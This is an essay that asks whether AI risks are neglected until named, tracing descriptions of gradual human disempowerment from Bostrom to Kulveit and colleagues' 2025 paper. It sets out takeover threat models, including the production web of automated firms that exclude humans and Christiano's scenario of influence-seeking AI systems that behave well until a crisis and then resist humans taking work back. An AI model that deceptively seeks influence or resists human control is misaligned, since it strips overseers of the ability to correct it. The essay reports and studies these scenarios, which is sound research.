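# Are AI risks neglected until someone names them?

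## The claim, and what counts as a risk without a name

Competitive delegation means handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) to avoid losing out to those who do. Suppose a dozen wholesalers supply a country's supermarkets with food. One of them lets an AI system choose its suppliers and agree prices, because the system reacts to a bad harvest within minutes, while the firm's buyers take days. Its costs fall and it wins contracts. A second wholesaler copies it to keep its customers. A third would rather have its buyers approve each deal, but by now the suppliers use AI systems too, and their offers expire before a person can read them. Ten years later, the experienced buyers have retired and no firm has trained new ones. Any wholesaler could still switch its system off, but it would go out of business within a month. The wholesalers might manage it together if they could agree on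 a date and find enough people who still knew how to buy food for a country. They ended up in this position even though none of them made a foolish decision and no AI system plotted against its owner.

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk describes a quicker process, in which one AI system, or several acting together, becomes far more capable in a short time, outwits the people in charge and takes over. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists eight works from 2008 to 2026 that share this picture and contrasts them with newer scenarios in which people lose influence bit by bit. The best known of these comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who named the slow version in their title, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind firms that do not. They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in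 any skill that AI looks likely to take over, which is how the wholesalers ran out of buyers.

Writers had described the slow version for years before 2025, but people seemed to do little work on it. One explanation is that it had no good label. A label is a word or short phrase that people use to refer to a problem without describing it again. A crisp label is easy to remember and refers to roughly the same problem for everyone who uses it. The naming hypothesis is that the lack of a crisp label itself causes people to work less on a risk.

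The idea behind the claim comes from advice to writers. In *Nonfiction Writing Advice* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander recommended "concept handles", catchy phrases that sum up complex topics. He wrote that people have many vague ideas they cannot put into words, and that it is "a big deal" to turn these into clear ideas they can discuss. Andy Matuschak, who collects notes on tools for thinking, adds that handles let people coordinate a discussion around something previously vague. Neither was writing about research funding, and the further claim that easier discussion leads to more work needs its own evidence.

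### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the naming hypothesis is that risks without names receive less work than risks with names, whether or not the name is the cause. To establish that, someone would have to list risks without looking at how much attention each had received, record which of them had names at a given date, and count the papers, people and money that went to each. The list is the hard part, because catalogues of AI risks consist of entries with headings, so a risk that nobody has named is likely to be missing from them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, collects experts' judgements on 24 risks. The experts gave each one a more than 5% likelihood of catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to address them, but gave no estimate for risks that were not on the list.

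Counting papers that contain a risk's name makes naming look more influential than it is. The count misses any papers on the problem written before someone coined the name. It also includes relabelling, where researchers use a popular new term to describe work they would have done anyway.

According to the causal version, risks receive less work *because* they lack names. A correlation cannot show this, since the order may run the other way. When a field is about to grow, people need something to call its workshops and grant programmes, and somebody supplies a name. Showing causation would require comparing the same risk with and without a name, everything else being equal. Failing that, names that appeared for reasons unconnected with the problem's prospects would help. The causal version implies that if somebody had found a good name for the wholesalers' problem in 2020, more people would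 have been working on it in 2021. It could also be true without any correlation. If researchers coin names mainly for problems that they struggle to get anyone to notice, named risks may have no more people working on them than unnamed ones, even if each name helped.

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that many important risks are systematically neglected today because they lack names. This requires names to have a large effect on how much work a risk gets. Someone could consistently believe that a good name gets a problem attention six months sooner without believing that there is any systematic neglect. Evidence for the strong form would have to include an estimate of how much work each risk deserves, which a count of papers does not provide. It would also have to come from people who can list important unnamed risks, and making such a list already begins to name them.

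### Little work and neglect

People often use "neglected" in two senses without distinguishing them. It can mean that few people work on a problem, or that fewer people work on it than its importance and tractability would justify. The strong form of the naming hypothesis requires the second sense.

The first meaning is the one in the standard formula. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and labour do the most good, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces this approach to Holden Karnofsky around 2013 and gives the quantitative version that Owen Cotton-Barratt developed in 2014:

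good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The three brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the last measures only how few people already work on a problem. It doesn't show by itself where one more person would do the most good, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people work on risk A and a thousand on risk B. One more person is a 10% increase for A and a 0.1% increase for B, so by this measure A is a hundred times as neglected. Suppose also that each 1% of extra resources solves 0.01% of A and 0.1% of B, and that solving 1% of the problem does one unit of good for A and ten for B. The extra person then solves either 0.1% of A or 0.01% of B, and each is worth 0.1 units. Although far fewer people work on A, it isn't being neglected relative to B, because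 an extra person would do equal good on either.

In practice, then, a risk is neglected in the sense that matters if the next researcher would do more good working on it than on the problems researchers now choose. Outsiders find this hard to judge, and *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the same forum, uses a small model to show why. The impact of work on a problem is (P + u) × ln r, where P is the importance and tractability that an observer can see, u is the part the observer cannot see, and r is the resources that others have put in. The value of a little more work is the derivative, (P + u) ÷ r. If other funders choose at random, a small r makes a problem more attractive. If they know something about u, they will have avoided problems where u is low, so a small r is also some evidence of a low u. In the extreme case, where all funders are well informed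 and share the observer's values, they shift money until every funded problem offers the same return, and the problems with no money are those that would have offered less.

A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) raised this worry about AI. The commenter supported publishing lists of neglected problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, but suspected that many entries would turn out to be "neglected for good reason". One weakness of the model is its assumption that each extra unit of resources achieves less than the one before. Five researchers are too few to fill a workshop or competently review one another's papers, so a sixth may add more than the fifth did. A field of that size could stay small even if its problems were promising to work on.

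Expert opinion offers some real cases. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate areas of AI safety research for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two scores. The specialists rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable for a two-year, $10 million project. A funder with roughly that budget isn't neglecting these areas by passing over them, though a government might be.

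People disagree about how much work competitive delegation deserves. Jedlička thinks the slow scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows things down. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, argue about it, organise and resist. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) lends this some support. Participants in its experiment could let an algorithm set their prices, and between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the arrangement and the stage of the experiment. The share then fell as they played more games, especially where they had to outsource the decision rather than just take a recommendation. So people do take decisions back, at least when they can choose again in every game and still know how to set a price. The wholesalers had neither advantage. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies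 enriched by AI will use their money to influence the governments and public opinion through which people would resist. If Jedlička is closer to the truth, though, the limited attention before 2025 looks more like a reasonable judgement than neglect.

### Degrees of being unnamed

"Unnamed" covers several conditions, and the naming hypothesis has more to offer in some than in others.

There are some risks that nobody has thought of. In *Hypocognition*, the psychologists Wu and Dunning (2018) define the title word as lacking the "cognitive or linguistic representations" of a concept. People in that state cannot be expected to know it, and Wu and Dunning find that they tend to apply a concept they do have to a case it does not fit. For example, a reader who knew only takeover scenarios might look for an AI system with a secret plan in the wholesalers' story. But this definition covers both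 lacking an idea and lacking a word for it, and the naming hypothesis has to separate the two. When the idea itself is missing, the first person to have it will raise the amount of work on the risk from nothing, whether or not they name it. Such risks may be very badly neglected, but their neglect is not evidence about the effect of names.

Other risks have been described but not named. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing wrote about machines taking control only once, in a piece published after his death, and that he did so by pointing to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The reference partly serves as a name for readers who know the novel, but they cannot search for it or put it in the title of a grant application. The naming hypothesis is most plausible in cases like this, because the idea exists but lacks a label.

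Some names did not spread. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) carefully described competitive delegation and named the wider class it belongs to. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to run its course whichever people or machines carry out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Few other writers adopted the term. Critch also mentions earlier candidates, including Alexander's "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans. A name that almost nobody uses does little to help people find the literature, so a study that counted such risks as named would understate whatever effect names have.

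"Loss of control" is the clearest case of a loose label, because people remember it but do not agree on what it means. The definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts, covers only scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal extends the phrase to a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", as many chatbots have done. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the bill's definition with a range of others and found no consensus on how capable the AI must be, or on whether people could recover control afterwards. Definitions from other industries did not help either, since carmakers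 use the phrase for a skid. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complains that even extensive discussions of the subject do not first establish what control is. Chin defines it as setting and getting goals, which implies that people can lose some control to quite unimpressive AI, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

Although the phrase "loss of control" is vague, it has entered law. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which place duties on developers to deal with loss of control. A label can therefore influence law without being precise, which counts against the view that a precise label is the main thing a risk needs.

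Precise terms are also hard to keep precise. Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for producing software with AI without caring about the code. By 23 March, the programmer Simon Willison was protesting that people used it for any programming with AI. He calls this "semantic diffusion", a phrase from Martin Fowler, who observed in 2006 that a term's definition weakens as the term spreads. The meaning of Willison's own coinage, "prompt injection", also drifted. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases, because both work by joining trusted and untrusted text. Readers who had never heard of SQL injection took it to mean typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. Willison thinks this happened because people guess at the meaning of a new term instead of looking it up.

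Any test of the naming hypothesis has to judge a label's crispness separately from its success. If "crisp" comes to mean "caught on", then crisp labels attract attention by definition. Researchers could measure crispness before anyone knows whether a term will spread, by asking people who have just seen the term for the first time to recall it a week later and to say which of several cases it covers.

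### What else arrives with a name

A new label usually comes with a description of the problem, and the description may be what readers needed. For example, the essay in which Alexander recommends concept handles also recommends concrete examples. He explains that "Meditations on Moloch", whose title contains one of his best handles, opened with fourteen examples before he tried to state the principle. Readers who came away with a clearer idea may owe it to the word "Moloch" or to the examples.

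Labels also come with a framing, which is an account of what causes the problem, who is harmed and what kind of work would help. Critch shows how much the framing matters by explaining one imagined catastrophe in two ways. On one account, many agents each played a part in destroying humanity, and the natural remedy is to build agents with strong preferences against pushing humans aside. On the other, competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded humans, and the remedy is to reduce the pressure. Both accounts describe the same events but lead to research programmes with little in common. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds another variant, labelled "gradual loss of control". It takes its scenario from work on gradual disempowerment but focuses on people who lose their jobs and cannot afford basic necessities, so much of the remedy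 is to meet social and economic needs. An economist might see a way to contribute there that a computer scientist would miss, whatever the problem was called.

A vivid example can spread without a label, because people can retell the story even if they forget what it was called. Critch's essay contains one such example, the story of the "production web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow. In one version, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. Goods are cheap and plentiful throughout, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against anyone. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen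 eventually run out.

A formal model gives researchers something to calculate or dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a small step towards one by representing human agency as a quantity H(t) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people have no meaningful influence and 1 means that they have strong influence. A low H at a given time is a permanent loss only if people also have no realistic means of ever restoring their influence. By this standard the wholesalers are dependent, and whether they are permanently disempowered depends on whether they could still agree on that date and train new buyers. The notation is conceptual shorthand and can't predict anything by itself, but it distinguishes low influence from permanent loss, which no label does.

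Kulveit and colleagues published a two-word label, a framing, a six-step argument and an account of the incentives that push firms to delegate, all in one paper. We therefore can't tell from the publication date which of these caused any later change in the field.

### Legibility

Legibility is how easily researchers, funders and decision-makers can recognise and understand a problem. A problem can be legible without having a name, or have a name and still be illegible. The two are easy to confuse, especially as Dai argues that problems which leaders find illegible are probably illegible to researchers and funders too, "and hence neglected".

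A hospital that relies on one company's AI system to read its scans cannot read them when the company's servers fail. Engineers call such a weakness a "single point of failure", but a hospital administrator who has never heard the term will understand the problem once it is described. Other problems have names, but most people cannot follow them. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists issues that Dai has spent years trying to explain, and suggests that many still need explaining to AI researchers, funders, company leaders and the public. The list includes metaphilosophy, which concerns what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal about how a rational agent should choose. Specialists use these names easily, but a minister's adviser would learn almost nothing from them, so a problem's legibility depends on the audience.

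Slow loss of control has met the same obstacle since it was named. Ten months after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, Stix and colleagues cited it in their survey of definitions but excluded human disempowerment from their report in a footnote because of its "uncertain nature". They knew the problem and its name but had no way to fit it into their method, which placed scenarios on a graph by severity and persistence and used economic impact as a stand-in for both. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy may look healthy by the usual measures while people lose their influence over it, and a graph of economic damage would not show that loss.

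## Slow loss of human control: how it was described before 2025

Between 2002 and the end of 2024, philosophers, bloggers and AI researchers published at least nine accounts of people gradually losing control to machines. Most included a name for the worry. The accounts differ on what drives the process and whether it could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask.

### Competition that leaves people out

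In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted the permanent disasters that could befall humanity partly by how fast they would unfold. Intelligent life dies out suddenly in a "bang", while in a "whimper" an advanced civilisation survives but gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value. His two main examples of whimpers were conquest by aliens, which he thought could be left to future generations, and the erosion of human values by evolution. He wanted strategists to take the second seriously straight away, because near-term choices might start a process that people might be unable to halt later.

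An appendix sets out the mechanism in eleven steps. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly and modify themselves before a rival overtook them, so competition among them would have effects much sooner. Bostrom then imagines "hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities they value, while other minds put everything into growth. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had but own a shrinking share of the total, but if those rights were weaker, they could lose everything and die out. A society could tax the other minds to keep its hobbyists competitive, but societies without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that the only way to avoid this might be a "singleton", a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, such as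 a democratic world government.

A wholesaler who keeps human buyers on principle is in much the same position as a hobbyist. Bostrom's competitors, though, were minds in a posthuman future, and few readers in 2002 could have done anything about them. He used the phrases "evolutionary whimper" and "evolution into oblivion" only in passing. He explored the idea further in a companion paper. He also complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks of any kind. That complaint also covered the accidental release of tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere, which already had a memorable name, "gray goo".

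Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) brings the idea closer to the present, starting with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change is more profitable. Later an automated fund owns the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would keep building mines, roads and factories and show the usual signs of growth, even though nobody wanted any of it.

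Alexander doubted parts of his own story. Every company starts out selling either to people or to other companies that eventually sell to people, so he thought a loop that served nobody would probably form only by accident. In his example, one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could keep trading forever whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. He ended by saying he did not expect this future, because superintelligent AI would probably arrive too suddenly for an economy to grow up around it. The post drew 395 comments, but it gave readers little reason to work on the problem, because Alexander explained the term and then predicted that what it described wouldn't happen.

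The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised a similar worry in 2018. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise their argument, AI that replaces workers and multiplies quickly could compete so hard for resources that people could no longer afford necessities, and people might be too weak to defend their property. This is close to what happens to Bostrom's hobbyists when property rights fail.

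### Measurement and delegation

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe that begins with goals people can measure quickly. Trial and error works well for such goals. A police force can easily test ways to reduce reported crimes, but it is much harder to test whether those methods prevent crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions get much better at pursuing the measurable goal than the real one. Eventually the police reduce complaints by hiding their failures and coercing the public, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People correct the measures for a while, but the system becomes too complicated to correct without more machine learning. Countries that slow down fall behind. Because people do get richer for a time, even experts cannot agree on whether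 anything has gone wrong.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of the post describes "going out with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a crisis makes it advantageous to stop. Someone who cited "What failure looks like" could therefore mean either a slow catastrophe or a sudden one. Both halves describe what Christiano expected if alignment researchers failed, so a reader who found the slow half convincing could respond by doing the alignment research that the field already favoured.

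On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained the loss of control in terms of delegation. He compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who do all the work. People could not take the work back, partly because they would have no other way to get it done and partly because the AI systems, which would be doing nearly everything, would not want them to.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, was already organised around delegation. It divides research by how many people are delegating and how many AI systems they delegate to. Most alignment research concerns one person and one system. The wholesalers are a case of "multi/multi delegation", in which many people or institutions delegate to many systems, and the agenda has a chapter on it. The types of risk it lists include "human enfeeblement" and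 one in which unemployment caused by automation leads step by step to extinction. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others, and Critch tried to make the danger more concrete by telling a story about it.

### The production web

Critch published the story in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A revised version appeared in *TASRA* ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), a 2023 academic paper he wrote with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The revised story goes as follows.

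1. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software, and managers discover that it can direct their staff without them.
2. One company develops an engineering version that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance packages, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country.
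3. Some firms insist on keeping human workers, but nearly all of them eventually close or give in.
4. Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they can supply everything they need. This group is the production web, and it can keep running without any input from outside.
5. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors find few records that a person could follow. Even the boards of directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
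6. People recognise the harm too late and have to decide together when and how to shut the web down by force. If they manage it, they face decades of hardship and possibly famine. If they don't, they may lose a war against the companies or die as resources run out.

Alexander could find no reason other than accident for the loop to close, but the fourth step gives one. A company that can agree a deal in seconds loses time whenever it deals with one that needs a week, so fast companies come to prefer other fast companies. Once they can do without slow customers, they no longer have a commercial reason to protect people.

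In the 2021 post, Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of being left behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency take over most of the economy within about a year, and give away houses and cars so nobody objects. People lose control in every version because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. This is why Critch called the process "agent-agnostic", and why he doubted that aligning or shutting down one system or company would stop it.

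Several readers disputed the fifth step in the comments. If a company's AI did what its owners wanted, they argued, it could automate fully, trade at top speed and still pass the proceeds on to its owners, who would want food and air. On this view, any harm would come from AI that didn't do what its owners wanted, which alignment researchers were already working on. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but they fail to agree on it.

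The critics also thought that looking after people would cost too little to matter. Suppose a firm reinvests 95% of its profits and spends the rest on its human owners, while the average firm reinvests 99%. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the firm has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99) and still has 69% of its original share of the economy. Critch answered that the cost would be larger during the early competition to automate, and that an advantage too small to alarm a regulator could still add up.

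The calculation seems right for people who only receive money, but it does not cover people who take part in decisions, like the wholesalers' buyers. A firm that waits for their approval loses the deal, which is much worse than growing slightly more slowly. The production web therefore explains more convincingly how people stop making decisions than how they starve. Even its explanation of how they stop making decisions assumes that markets quickly punish inefficiency. One reviewer of the post made every researcher they mentored study it, but pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

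### New names in 2023 and 2024

*TASRA* sorts harms from AI by who is accountable for them. It puts the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", the category for harms that no single group of creators is responsible for. The category also includes much smaller problems, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Another example is a hypothetical algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of the rejected people turn to theft, and their arrests confirm the prediction. Critch and Russell wanted regulators to deal with such problems early, and used food safety as a precedent. People can't taste traces of lead in food, so they depend on an agency to test for it.

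In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, took up Bostrom's theme in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". By Kulveit and colleagues' summary, Hendrycks argued that evolution generally favours selfish species, that future AIs will probably be among them, and that this could lead to human extinction. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which many AI-related harms weaken political and economic institutions until some shock makes them collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compared the accumulative kind to slowly boiling a frog. Unlike in the wholesalers' story, where customers go on getting their food, institutions here visibly weaken before they collapse.

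In October 2024, Critch introduced another name, "industrial dehumanization", for the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He put the chance of extinction by this route at about 50% and thought humanity would most likely give up control in the 2030s. Critch was a well-known researcher, but his forecast appeared in a post called "My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech", where few people looking for research on human disempowerment would have expected to find it.

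In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had also been arguing this point for some time, "with little success". He recalls trying out the term "the Phase 2 problem". In Phase 1, people have to align AI with its users and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to stay in control of a world where AI is better than they are at essentially everything, even though anyone who hands more decisions to AI gains an advantage over those who don't. He welcomed *Gradual Disempowerment* because he hoped a better, more formal and more credible explanation would succeed where his had not, and he did not suggest that he had lacked a better name.

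### Why none of the names spread

Slow loss of human control had names before 2025, but none of them spread. Kulveit and colleagues cited most of this literature but chose a new name. The table compares the earlier names.

| Name | Source | In its title? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary whimper | Bostrom | No | Competition among future minds that eliminates what people value |
| Ascended economy | *Ascended Economy?* | Yes | Companies that trade without serving anyone |
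| Going out with a whimper | *What failure looks like* | No | Institutions that pursue measurable goals too effectively |
| Multi/multi delegation | *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* | No | Any delegation by many parties to many AI systems, harmful or not |
| Robust agent-agnostic process | *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* | Yes | Any process that continues whoever carries out the steps |
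| Production web | The same post | No | Automated industries that supply one another |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Critch and Russell | No | Any large-scale harm for which no one group is accountable |
| Accumulative risk | Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Yes | Many AI harms that build up to a collapse |
| Industrial dehumanization | Critch, 2024 | No | Industries that can sustain an economy without people |
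| Phase 2 problem | *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* | No | Staying in control after solving alignment |

Obscurity is a poor explanation for why people did not adopt these names, at least within AI safety, because many people came across the descriptions. Christiano's post received 437 points from readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and the editors featured it. Critch's post on agent-agnostic processes received 271 points and 64 comments on the same forum. A reading group at Oregon State University discussed it, and a strategy curriculum from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, links to it. *TASRA* reached people who do not read forums, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large review of how researchers classify AI risks, includes it.

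Most of the names are too narrow or too broad. "Ascended economy" and "production web" refer only to companies, so they leave out governments and culture, which Kulveit and colleagues included. "Robust agent-agnostic process" is too broad because it includes wars and, as Critch stressed, some processes that are good for people. "Diffusion of responsibility" was already a term in psychology for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. A researcher writing about people gradually losing influence over the economy and the state would have needed a paragraph of explanation to use any of these names.

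Critch probably made it harder for any of these names to spread, because he had the most reason to repeat them but kept coining new ones instead. Alone or with a co-author, he coined five of the ten names in the table, as well as "human enfeeblement", in less than five years. Of these, only "production web" reappears in *TASRA* as the name of the same thing. Only three of the ten names in the table appear in the titles of the works that introduced or explained them, so someone who saw a reference to one of the other works would not have learned the name from it.

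Bad timing could explain why the names from 2002 and 2016 failed, since few people then were delegating anything important to AI. It is a weaker explanation for the later names. *TASRA* came out in June 2023, a few weeks after leading scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Industrial dehumanization" preceded "gradual disempowerment" by only three months. If the second term did much better than the first, AI progress between October and January is unlikely to be the reason. But the two differ in almost every other respect, since the first appeared in a personal post about a career choice and the second in a six-author paper with a detailed argument.

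Faults in a name are easy to find after it has failed. If "gradual disempowerment" had disappeared, its eight syllables and the lack of any mention of AI would look like obvious reasons. A fairer comparison would apply the recall test for crispness to all the names, using people who have never heard of any of them.

### How much work there was

The people who complained about a lack of work gave their own judgement rather than counting it. In 2021 Critch wrote that risks from agent-agnostic processes were getting too little technical attention, and that most of the people discovering and publicizing them came from the humanities and social sciences. Critch and Russell wrote that most papers on extinction-level and other society-wide risks had focused on a single misaligned AI system. Kulveit and colleagues thought that concerns about deliberate misuse and sudden takeover had motivated most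 of the work on existential risk from AI. The three statements agree, but Critch wrote or co-wrote two of them, and all three came from people arguing for more work on the subject.

The links to a post roughly show how people used it. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to Critch's post, with some counted twice because they appeared on two forums. Many are annual reviews, reading lists, prize announcements and appeals for funds. These show that people knew about the post, but not that they built on it. A few look more like research responses, such as "Clarifications about structural risk from AI" (2022) and "The need for multi-agent experiments" (2024). Christiano's post led to at least two attempts to clarify it or summarise the discussion, and to an essay on what economists' research on principals and agents could contribute.

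Any count would also depend on how broadly the subject is defined. Critch pointed out that many AI researchers outside the safety community already studied how groups of learning systems form alliances or exhaust shared resources. He mentioned *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind, as a rare example of work that connected this field with existential risk. There was a fair amount of work on slow loss of control by 2021 if we include research on cooperation among AI systems, which had its own name, but far less if we include only papers about humanity losing its influence.

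In the discussion under the 2021 post, Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years, partly because colleagues such as Christiano doubted that the research he recommended would help. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared a little under four years later, but some of the preparation for it had begun much earlier. In June 2022 the founders of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which works on related questions, announced the group in a post that links to *What failure looks like*. Kulveit, one of the people who named the problem, belonged to that group when the 2025 paper came out.

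## What followed the term "gradual disempowerment"

Kulveit and his five co-authors coined "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025. They started by asking why economies and governments serve people at all, a question earlier writers had mostly passed over. They argued that these systems serve people because they have always depended on them, and that AI could end that dependence.

### The six claims

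Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments are roughly aligned with human interests.
2. Several things keep them aligned, including votes, consumers' choices and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on advanced AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues its targets more ruthlessly, which could make the system serve people worse still.
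5. Once one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could lose their influence gradually and perhaps permanently. In the extreme case, they could die out.

The first claim is more modest than it sounds. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, notes in its profile of the problem that economies and states also produce wars and pollution. On balance, though, there are now more people, and they are richer and live longer.

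The second claim relies on a distinction Kulveit and colleagues make between explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and implicit control, which people have because a system cannot run without them. Shoppers have explicit control over the food wholesalers, since they can refuse to buy bad bread. The wholesalers' human buyers had implicit control, because a firm that wanted to sell contaminated grain needed some of them to arrange it, and they could refuse or tell a newspaper. Nobody designed that safeguard, and it disappeared when software took over the buying.

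States depend on people in a similar way, because they need taxpayers and soldiers. In an October 2026 interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compared future states run mostly by AI to today's oil states. Oil states can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens, and they tend to be authoritarian. The comparison gives the third claim some historical support. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Several countries that lead in AI are also established democracies.

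The fourth claim resembles Christiano's worry about institutions that pursue measurable goals too well. The fifth is a reason people might fail to put things right. They usually use one system to correct another, as when voters ask the state to stop a company from poisoning a river, but this fails if rich companies have already swayed the state.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone being deceived. In one example from 80,000 Hours, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. A board that has experienced this will hesitate to overrule its AI again.

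The argument depends mostly on the third claim. If laws, ownership or the AI systems' own instructions can make an economy serve people it no longer needs, the last three claims are much weaker.

### What the paper added besides a name

Bostrom, Alexander and Critch had described how competition could exclude people, mainly from the economy. Kulveit and colleagues added an account of what people lose when that happens, and extended the analysis to culture and the state. This widened the range of people who might work on the problem. 80,000 Hours recommends it to people with backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning.

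The paper also suggested work for those people. Its proposals include metrics of human and AI influence over economic, cultural and political systems, rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. It also proposes research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values in systems that contain many people and many AIs. Metrics come first on the list, and most of the research that followed is about measuring or modelling a loss of influence. This is consistent with the agenda attracting researchers, although they might have started with measurement anyway.

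The name does seem to have made earlier work easier to find. The reading list in the 80,000 Hours profile includes the earlier accounts by Christiano, Critch and Russell, Hendrycks, and Kasirzadeh. A newcomer who found one of them would not necessarily have found the rest, but all of them now appear under one searchable heading.

### Who took up the term

80,000 Hours published its profile of the problem in April 2025, three months after the paper. It marked the profile "exploratory" and said it felt very uncertain how likely the scenarios were. It also listed several reasons for doubt, such as that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or that there might be no good solutions to work on. It still recommended more research, and later listed the problem among its "emerging priorities".

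In July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic conferences. It appeared as a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting results. Its new title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, stated the conclusion more bluntly.

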